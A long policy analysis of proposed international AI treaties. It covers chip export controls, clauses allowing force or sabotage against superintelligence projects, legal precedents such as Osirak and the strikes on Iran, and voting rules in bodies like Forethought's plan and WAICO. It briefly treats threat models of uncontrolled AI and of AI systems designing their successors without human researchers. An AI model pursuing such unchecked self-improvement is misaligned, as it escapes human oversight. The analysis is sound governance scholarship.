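A country cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own. ORF Middle East, a research organisation in Dubai, argues that repeated sanctions and export controls push middle powers towards technological independence, and that states with capable industries and other partners withstand the pressure best. China fits that description better than any other country. According to War on the Rocks, an American security publication, even Japan and the Netherlands, two of America's closest partners, never matched every part of the American controls. They did not, for example, forbid their citizens to work in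 advanced Chinese chip factories.

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States should accept no binding limits, because safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, which would use any American restraint to catch up or overtake. They also doubt that governments could monitor AI as they monitor nuclear weapons, because training is getting cheaper and no state would open its models and data to foreign inspectors.

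Denying chips to outsiders partly answers the objection, because it slows them down whether or not they keep their promises. It would work well against Saudi Arabia, which would need decades and a great deal of foreign help to build a chip industry from nothing, but poorly against China, which already makes some AI chips and is working to make the rest. The objection is therefore strongest against a coalition that excludes China. If China joined, McBride and Thierer's doubts about monitoring would still apply, but any outsider trying to catch up, as they fear, would be a country that cannot make the chips.

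Even then, members would be wise not to restrict trade with the remaining outsiders too severely. A government that can rent supervised chips at a fair price, and expects to keep doing so, has little reason to spend billions making inferior ones. If it fears that a change of policy in Washington or Beijing will cut it off, it may make them anyway. Members could remove much of that fear, with little sacrifice, by offering long contracts for supervised computing that they could cancel only after a breach of the training limit.

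## Force against non-members

A government that expects to control superintelligence may refuse supervised chips, accept the sanctions and continue its project. Some proposals would then let other states disable the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by military strike.

### What the proposals allow

Article XII of the MIRI draft calls such operations Protective Actions. Any single party may take them against a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if there is "credible evidence" that the target is working towards superintelligence or imminently intends to. Scher and colleagues attach conditions:

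- Force is a last resort. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations".
- The action must be necessary and proportionate. It may not serve to take territory or resources, or to change a regime.
- The acting state must publish a statement of what it is targeting and when it will stop, at the outset or as soon as security permits.
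- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the target gives up or destroys its chips, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed.
- Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

Several of these conditions are loose. Almost any alarm about superintelligence would be time-sensitive, so parties could almost always use the exception to skip the earlier steps. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so it could not fault an American strike unless the United States agreed. Only parties may complain that another party has misused Article XII, so a bombed non-member could not.

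Under the middle-powers proposal, the coalition would recognise "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat tantamount to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. The proposal's escalating economic penalties are meant to make force unnecessary.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. The sabotage would be covert at first, followed by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, attacks on data centres. Because every power expects this, none should race. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds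 that more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement. The main red line in that paper is the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. Under this account, no country is a member or an outsider, and the United States is as much a possible target as any other.

### Self-defence before an attack

MIRI describes Article XII as acknowledging a right that states already have, and the article cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as the basis for that right. The clause justifies force against a non-member only if this reading of existing law is correct.

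Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". O'Meara (2022) calls the armed attack a hurdle that a state must clear before it may use force on its own. Lawyers have long disputed whether a state may use force before an attack occurs.

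Those who think force against non-members can be permitted usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship, killing at least one American. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

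A training run would rarely meet that standard, because it takes weeks or months. Hendrycks and Khoja unintentionally strengthen this objection when they answer critics who fear that automated research could produce superintelligence within days. They reply that most projections range from months to years, which leaves rivals plenty of time to respond. That would also give rivals time to deliberate and to go to the Security Council.

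The best legal argument for acting early uses a looser test, under which a defender may act once it has reached its last chance to prevent the attack. For superintelligence, that chance might pass long before anyone fired a shot. But even this test assumes that an attack is coming. *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, quotes a much broader formula from an older writer, which makes the same assumption because it covers preparations that suggest "an intention to attack". A laboratory that carelessly lost control of its system would have no such intention, though a government racing to dominate its rivals might.

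The International Court of Justice has also read Article 51 narrowly. In 1986 it held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and that supplying weapons to another country's rebels does not. In 2005 it said that Article 51 does not let states use force outside its limits to protect perceived security interests. The middle powers' claim that research amounts to an attack is therefore a proposal to change the law. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as governments grasp the danger. They may be right, but a coalition with a fifth of the world's people could not change the law for everyone else.

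Members cannot agree among themselves to remove a non-member's protection against the use of force. Including such a provision could make the treaty void, because Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, and the ban on aggression is such a norm.

The clause would carry more weight against members, who have consented to it, but it could still be abused. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to "take action" in Cyprus if they could not agree to act together, but only to restore its constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, five days after a coup backed by the Greek government, and its troops are still there.

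### Cyber operations

*Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, explains that most disruptive cyber operations probably fall below the threshold for a use of force. A state that carries out an operation below that threshold need not claim self-defence, though other limits still apply, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reportedly in an American and Israeli operation, is a harder case. Many lawyers call it a use of force, but no government has done so.

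International law lets a state take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, only when another state's breach has injured it. Countermeasures may not involve force. A non-member does not commit a breach merely by exceeding a limit it never accepted. To justify countermeasures, members would have to show that it broke a duty that binds all states, such as the duty to prevent serious harm abroad.

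Members that use force could also plead necessity, which excuses an act that is the only way to avert a "grave and imminent peril". In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. That is probably the most helpful precedent for the three proposals. But members would have to prove that the danger is certain when experts disagree about it, and the plea does not excuse aggression.

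### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The attack killed ten Iraqis and a French technician. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to build a bomb, and that striking it once it was running could have spread radioactive material over the city. Israel was arguing that this was its last chance to act, and the argument for stopping an AI project before it succeeds is similar.

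In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council noted that Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and had accepted inspections, and it called the attack a serious threat to the inspection system. But it imposed no sanctions on Israel.

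For years many people considered the strike a success anyway, because Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 2011 Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used Iraqi sources to reach a more mixed verdict. She found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the strike, and that Saddam Hussein started a secret one afterwards. The new programme had to use a slower and harder technical route, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though some of his other claims proved unreliable. The 1991 war and the inspectors who followed it ended the programme.

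The strike closed one route to a bomb but probably made Saddam more determined to find another. AI researchers who lost a large data centre could likewise move to smaller, hidden clusters and more efficient algorithms.

### Iran since 2025

Several Western governments were more supportive of Israel's 2025 attack on Iran than they had been of the Osirak strike. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June. The US government said it was preventing an imminent threat and supporting Israel's self-defence.

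Völkerrechtsblog, a forum for international lawyers, found no public evidence that Israel's last chance to stop an Iranian armed attack had come, and judged Israel's operation preventive and unlawful. It also reported that the United States, Australia, Germany and France had backed Israel's claim of self-defence, openly or by implication, without explaining the legal basis. But President Macron of France said that the American strikes were not legal, though he shared their aim. Russia, China and Pakistan condemned the American strikes. *Weapons of Legal Justification* (Naderi 2025), published in an Iranian law journal, argues that the case for pre-emptive force rests on scholars and military manuals from a few Western states that reinforce one another. The Security Council passed no equivalent of Resolution 487, and the United States could have vetoed one.

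The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also left inspectors knowing less. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the agency could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone.

In early 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A commentary with a Xinhua dateline of 5 March, reproduced in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), called the killing a violation of the Charter's basic principles and warned that any country at odds with a powerful state might face the same threat. The study rates the commentary as AI-written, and it is not a formal legal position, but China had also condemned the 2025 strikes as a breach of the Charter. Although the MIRI draft forbids using Protective Actions for regime change, the attack that killed Iran's head of state came less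 than nine months after the strikes on its nuclear sites.

### Why Iraq and Iran are imperfect precedents

Scher and colleagues cite Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq over its obstruction of inspectors as precedents for Article XII. But both countries belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors had at least some access to their sites. A country outside an AI treaty would have made no such promise, so the legal case for striking it would be weaker and the evidence probably thinner. However, striking a non-member would not lead members to think that they gain no protection by accepting inspectors.

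The closer comparison is with India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined. All three built nuclear weapons without anyone bombing their programmes. China was also an outsider in July 1963, when President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. Neither superpower attacked the programme, and China tested a bomb the next year. The MIRI draft would have the United States and China be ready to take such action against others.

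A reader commenting on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* objected that no treaty against nuclear proliferation had authorized force, yet nuclear weapons spread less than many experts feared. The objection has some weight, but governments had decades to contain each new nuclear state and might not have that long with superintelligence.

### The case for an explicit threat

Scher and colleagues include the use of force in the agreement because they think deterrence is essential to it. A government that wrongly sees superintelligence as a prize needs to know in advance that others will stop it. If it believes them, they won't have to use force. States that feared for their survival would act even without a clause, but writing one lets the drafters set limits. Failing to act could also lead to human extinction, which is irreversible, whereas a data centre bombed by mistake can be rebuilt.

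On its own, that last argument would permit too many attacks. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths, which would seem to justify bombing almost any large cluster. The calculation also has to include the risk of starting a war and the chance of being wrong.

The deterrence argument also has a legal problem, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it is unlawful too. A clause that threatened non-members with illegal strikes could therefore breach the Charter even if no strike took place.

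Deterrence may also fail in practice. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that stops its programme loses it, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. Suppose a government values finishing first at 100 units and thinks it has a 20% chance of doing so before anyone strikes. If it would lose only the programme by failing, racing is worth 20 units and stopping is worth nothing. The threat works only if failure brings a further loss of at least 25 units (0.8 × 25 = 0.2 × 100), or if stopping brings benefits worth 20. Access to supervised chips could provide those benefits without threats of more destruction. David Abecassis, one of the four writers of the MIRI draft, has likewise argued that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

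Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a state that keeps racing. That state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

### Error, escalation and nuclear weapons

A data centre used to train a forbidden model can look much the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions, so intelligence agencies could mistake one for the other. If one of fifty suspicious data centres housed a superintelligence project, and agencies flagged real projects 90% of the time and innocent sites 5% of the time, they should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones. Almost three-quarters of the alarms would be wrong. A false alarm may have led the United States to destroy a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in August 1998. It relied partly on a soil sample that it said contained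 an ingredient of nerve gas, but outside experts later disputed the evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this danger and think that agreed steps and better transparency would reduce it. But those steps may not stay available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

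A threat of force against a nuclear-armed non-member is barely credible. If the United States and China led the coalition, that non-member might be Russia, India, Pakistan or North Korea. The middle powers have a worse problem, because the states they most need to stop are the United States and China. A self-defence clause aimed at either country would invite retaliation without deterring it.

Some analysts would rather prepare to withstand a rival's success. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Resilience makes sense against a rival's military advantage, but it would offer little protection against an uncontrolled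 system that could kill everyone, which is the danger MIRI has in mind.

### Questions to ask of a force clause

The three texts give different answers on who may act, and when.

| Question | MIRI draft | Middle-powers proposal | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Any party, with later review by the Executive Council | Coalition members | Each state for itself |
| On what evidence? | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Research dangerous enough to count as an imminent threat | Its own intelligence |
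| After which steps? | Sanctions and a UN appeal, unless time is short | Rising economic penalties | Milder sabotage |

If a state decides for itself whether the clause permits its use of force, the clause's limits depend on that state's honesty. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes how the United States presented its January 2026 raid on Caracas, which captured Venezuela's president, as law enforcement. A government could similarly call an attack a Protective Action. The Security Council should therefore decide whether to allow armed force against a non-member, and it would be easier to use with the United States and China both in the coalition.

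A clause that allows force against non-members should specify the evidence required, such as an identified site, a model or research programme above a stated limit, and a reason to think that disaster is near. People outside the acting government should test that evidence before a strike, because a later review cannot undo it. The non-member should also have a chance to clear itself by admitting inspectors.

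The text should name each measure a state must try before using force, set a deadline for it, and define the emergencies that allow a state to skip it. It should also say who compensates the victims of a mistaken use of force, which Article XII does not.

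## Giving members different rights and votes

In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council made up at first of only the United States and China would review any attack on a forbidden AI project. Sixty other countries could join the treaty and still have no say in that review. The traditional alternative is one vote for each member. The League of Nations followed that rule, according to KEI's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024), and the UN General Assembly still does. Drafters can also give founders, observers and permanent members different rights, weight the votes, or give some members different duties.

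### Founders, latecomers and observers

Founders write the text, and later members usually have to accept it. A treaty can reduce this disadvantage for governments whose parliaments are slow to ratify. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute* let states that had signed but not ratified vote at the first session of the assembly and win seats on the council, but they lost those rights at later sessions unless they ratified. An AI treaty could do the same, so that a government still waiting for its parliament could help choose the first inspectors and would have a reason to ratify quickly.

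Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed WAICO's founding agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They were the first countries to sign after the 29 founders, who had signed two weeks earlier. Their signatures bring the number of UN members covered by WAICO, the Council of Europe's AI convention or the San Francisco Declaration to at least 87.

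Observers attend meetings without voting but can still have influence. The charter of CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, lets "active observers" join the board's discussions and propose items for its agenda. The same status would suit AI companies, because they have information that an AI inspectorate needs but should not vote on the limits it places on them. It would suit Taiwan less well, because an organisation can stop inviting an observer, as the World Health Organization did with Taiwan.

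### Permanent seats

All five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any change to the UN Charter, so none can lose its seat against its will. Since 2005 the African Union has asked for at least two permanent seats with vetoes, and Africa still has none. Permanent seats for today's leading AI powers would be just as hard to revise, and the list of leading powers could change much faster.

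The IAEA ties some seats on its Board of Governors to a country's nuclear capability. The board has 35 members with one vote each. The outgoing board picks the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced country from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the agency's general conference elects the other 22. Producing raw materials such as uranium counts as capability, so a country can qualify as a supplier. Under a similar test for AI, the Netherlands could qualify for its chip-making machines even though it has no frontier developer.

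Judging capability is still partly political. South Africa was the most advanced country in its region in nuclear technology when it lost its seat on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board to Egypt in 1977. The formula for allocating seats is also hard to update. In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the board to 43, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

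The Board of Peace, which Donald Trump set up in 2026 and chairs, is at the other extreme. Mondaq's *The Newly Established Board of Peace* explains that the chairman can veto resolutions and decisions on membership, and has final authority to interpret the charter. A government that joined on those terms would have no protection if the chairman turned against it.

### Votes in proportion to investment

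Intelsat, which Forethought uses as its model, gave more votes to countries that invested more. The United States started with 61% of the votes in 1964. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, held the American share and cast its votes. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest investor plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States needed the support of at least one other member to make them.

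According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international organisation. The 1964 terms were explicitly temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member at 40% of the votes on the board.

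ITER, a joint project on nuclear fusion, also weights votes. The EU has about 45% of the vote, and the other members, including the United States, China, Russia and India, have roughly 10% each. But ITER decides many questions unanimously, and any member can block those decisions, whatever its share of the vote.

The lack of weighted votes, which Forethought gives as the reason the United States is not in the International Seabed Authority, is only part of the explanation. In 1994 governments rewrote the authority's rules, largely to satisfy the United States and other industrial countries. They divided its council into groups of states, let a majority in any one group block a decision, and reserved a seat for the country with the largest economy. The Senate has not approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so the United States has never joined the authority or taken that seat.

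### Working through Forethought's shares

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project gives the United States 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. It reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the training limit, and offers the remaining 23% to other members, including companies. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes. Major ones, such as which goals to build into the AI or when to release a model, need two-thirds.

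If every share carried a vote, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, would be impossible without it, because everyone else together has only 48%. All nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to make major decisions without anyone else. But if a founder with more than a third of a percentage point disagreed, the rest would need outside votes.

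However, companies' shares carry no vote, and the plan does not specify whether those shares still count towards the total. If they don't, everyone else's percentage rises.

| Shares that count towards the total | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except 11.5 that companies hold | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| All except 23 that companies hold | 67.5% | 87.0% |

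Once companies held 22 of the 100 shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two-thirds, and could then make major decisions alone too. The same would be true before anyone had bought any of the 23%, if unsold shares did not count.

Whether the United States, the largest member, needs any partners depends on whether companies' shares stay in the total, which the drafting leaves unclear. If they stayed in and companies held all 23 points, the United States would need another 14.7 points from the 25 that other governments held. Countries in good standing could supply at most 10, so the United States would always need some of the other founders.

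As a second safeguard, Forethought's main proposal requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The United States would need five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty text in the appendix leaves this requirement out. Intelsat's original rule would also stop the United States from passing major decisions alone, however many shares dropped out, because each decision would need the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points.

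A country needs more than 1% of the investment to have a seat on the project's board. If the eight other founders divided their 15% in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and the Netherlands about 0.95%, based on the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates. The Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV lithography machines, would just miss a seat, so the founders would have to divide the shares some other way. Poorer countries could not afford a seat. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1% of that is $10 billion, more than four times Lesotho's annual GDP.

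Forethought would replace these terms with permanent ones within five years of AGI's development, or by 2045 if that comes first. A second negotiation reduced American control of Intelsat, but one for AGI might come too late, because a government that already had most of the votes and half of the data centres would have little reason to give anything up. The other founders should settle the permanent voting rule before training starts.

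### Different duties for different members

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives each member one vote at review conferences but divides members into two classes with different duties. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Those five may keep their weapons, must not help others get them, and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members must not acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections.

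The parties also have unequal power over amendments. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, and that majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board.

The MIRI draft has no such classes. The United States and China would face the same training limit as Lesotho and would also admit inspectors. But existing models would stay in use, so the limit would preserve the advantage of countries whose companies had already trained the best ones. Open-weight models reduce this advantage because anyone with enough chips can run them. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that two of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took several times more compute to train than the draft would allow for a new model. The best closed models, however, would remain under their owners' control.

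Different duties can also favour weaker members. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-damaging chemicals ten extra years to meet the limits. An AI treaty could give poorer members longer to set up their own regulators and chip registers, but it could not safely give any member extra time to stop dangerous training.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council grow to include other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. They want rule changes to need the agreement of only a few governments, so that the coalition can respond quickly.

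Suppose each council member independently has a 90% chance of accepting an urgent change, and all must agree. Two members would pass it 81% of the time, nine would 39% of the time, and 35 less than 3% of the time. The odds fall this low only because every member must agree, and the IAEA's 35-member board avoids the problem by voting. The United States and China would not accept being outvoted on their own security, but each could keep a veto while the other members decided by majority.

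A council that can tighten the rules quickly can also loosen them quickly. If the two superpowers both came to believe that superintelligence was safe, or that they could share the profits, they might raise the limit together while every other member bore the risk. The treaty should let the council tighten limits at once, for a few months, until all the members have voted. Raising a limit should require the consent of both superpowers and a majority of the other parties.

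The ozone treaty is a precedent for counting two groups' votes separately. Its 1987 text let two-thirds of the voting parties adjust the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals if those parties accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. In 1990 negotiators replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other members. The same meeting created the fund that persuaded China and India to join, so nobody can tell how much the new voting rule contributed to their decision.

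### How WAICO votes

WAICO's rules for dividing votes among its members do not appear to be public. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" in its summary but gives no voting rule. Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), an article by a Hungarian law lecturer, noted two days after the signing that the agreement was unpublished. Outsiders therefore did not know how the organisation would admit members, how it would work or who would pay for it.

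Ludovika compares WAICO to two banks that China helped to create because Western governments would not give up their lead in the older ones. In one, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 75%. In the other, the New Development Bank, the five founders hold equal shares, and their combined vote can never fall below 55%. Either would be a plausible model for WAICO and would protect China's position.

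The missing voting rule matters to any country China invites. In November the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States would be joining a body whose rules China and its partners had already written. American officials would have good reason to ask for the voting rules first, as African officials would if Washington invited them to join Forethought's project.

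### The dispute over legitimacy

Forethought concedes that its group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. A small group can agree faster, and the United States would probably refuse a project it could not largely control. The case for giving powerful countries more say is even stronger for a halt on superintelligence, because a council that outvoted the United States or China could not make either obey.

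Many governments object to this kind of arrangement. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI and that every nation needed to be included. In July 2025 Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned a BRICS summit against letting AI become a privilege of a few countries. Two months later the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, India and Pakistan, backed a central role for the UN in decisions on AI, in a statement that GMT8 Press (2025) reposted. In a paper for a UN commission, China (2025) called for "open, fair and effective" governance built on consensus.

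Governments are less consistent in practice, and may join small groups they dislike in principle when the terms suit them. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in creating WAICO, Xinhua reported, so a strong leader does not deter every smaller country. In trade talks, the African, Caribbean and Pacific group of states criticises deals among only some members of the World Trade Organization. But two-thirds of the group's members have joined one such deal, on investment, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out.

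A seat does not guarantee influence either. *A Louder Global South, an Unchanged Global Order* argues that poorer countries have recently gained a good deal of voice in global institutions but much less authority to make rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the main international work on AI. A country with two officials working on AI cannot follow five negotiations at once, whatever its voting rights. Paying for its delegates and technical advisers might give it more influence than a slightly larger vote.

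Recent climate talks suggest how much governments care about who runs an institution. At the November 2026 conference in Antalya, developing countries wanted a dedicated body to oversee help for workers and communities affected by the move away from fossil fuels. Richer countries preferred to coordinate existing bodies, and the talks ran two days over. Kung (2026), in *Just Transition Mechanism operationalised through phased approach*, reports that the compromise left the design for 2027. Ghana, speaking for the African Group, said the work was progressing "but not in the best interest for the continent". Kung writes for an advocacy organisation that sides with developing countries, but the delay is not in doubt.

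### Whether states keep rules that others wrote

A small founding group would lose little by leaving other states out unless states obey rules better when they have helped write them. The best evidence for such an effect comes from individuals. In a 2010 study, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had people play a game in which each could gain by cheating a partner. Groups of four voted on whether to fine cheats, and a computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or impose a choice. The fine increased cooperation about 40% more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The researchers compared people who had voted the same way, so the difference did not arise simply because more cooperative people had voted for the fine.

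The economist Pranab Bardhan found something similar outside the laboratory when he studied 48 irrigation systems in southern India and interviewed 480 farmers. Farmers who believed that most farmers had helped to write the water rules had a higher opinion of the rules and of how well their neighbours followed them. Where farmers believed that the local elite had written the rules, they maintained the canals less well. But farmers might also credit themselves with rules that work and blame the elite for ones that fail.

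Evidence from states gives less support to the case for wide participation. Eight countries in central and eastern Europe joined the EU in 2004 and had to adopt a huge body of law they had not helped to write. The political scientist Ulrich Sedelmeier found that in their first four years nearly all of them complied better than nearly all of the 15 older members, as measured by the EU's cases against governments for breaking its law. Those cases reveal a failure to pass required laws more reliably than they reveal weak enforcement, and other researchers found that several of the new members applied some of the rules poorly. Still, the rewards of EU membership seem to have mattered more to compliance than helping to write the rules.

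The nuclear treaty's history supports the same conclusion. Most of its parties took no part in the committee that negotiated it. Of the more than 180 parties without the right to nuclear weapons, the IAEA's board has found six in breach of their inspection agreements: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. Romania was on the negotiating committee. India and Brazil were too, but that did not make the terms acceptable to them. India never joined the treaty, and Brazil did not join until 1998.

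Participation did change the treaty, however. The matching American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 contained no binding article on disarmament. The two governments added one in January 1968, under pressure from countries without nuclear weapons. The article gave those countries more reason to join, and they have relied on it ever since.

None of this evidence tests an AI treaty directly, and the nuclear count excludes any cheating that inspectors never found. Still, the evidence suggests that a small group could start a regime and get good compliance if membership brought large benefits. Drafters should still consult widely before finalizing the text, because other governments may notice burdens that the founders overlook. The Netherlands and South Korea need more than consultation, since either could cripple the regime by refusing to cooperate.

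### Signs that unequal terms are failing

Members who resent their position seldom leave at once. Earlier institutions suggest three things to watch for.

| Sign | Earlier case | What to watch for in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled accessions | Almost all of the first 60 states to ratify the law of the sea convention were developing countries, because most industrial states rejected its seabed rules | Chip-producing states sign but do not ratify |
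| Rival bodies | The Soviet Union and its allies set up Intersputnik in 1971, with one vote per country, as an alternative to Intelsat | Members build a second inspectorate or share chips outside the first |
| Demands to reopen the text | New African and Asian members pressed the UN to enlarge the Security Council, which grew from 11 seats to 15 in 1965 | Members call for a conference on votes or training limits |

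Each of these signs can have another cause. A government may be slow to ratify because its parliament is busy, and the Soviet Union would probably have wanted its own satellites under any voting rule. WAICO and Pax Silica already look like rivals, but not because of a dispute over votes in a shared AI treaty, since no such treaty exists. The evidence is stronger when several governments object to the same clause, or when a state cites the voting rule as its reason for refusing to ratify.

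Discontent can also last for decades without destroying a regime. The nuclear review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, and in 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Yet North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI halt might not survive that much discontent, because it could end if just one state with a large cluster left. If some governments demand to renegotiate the agreement, the other members should therefore take the demand seriously while those governments still admit inspectors.
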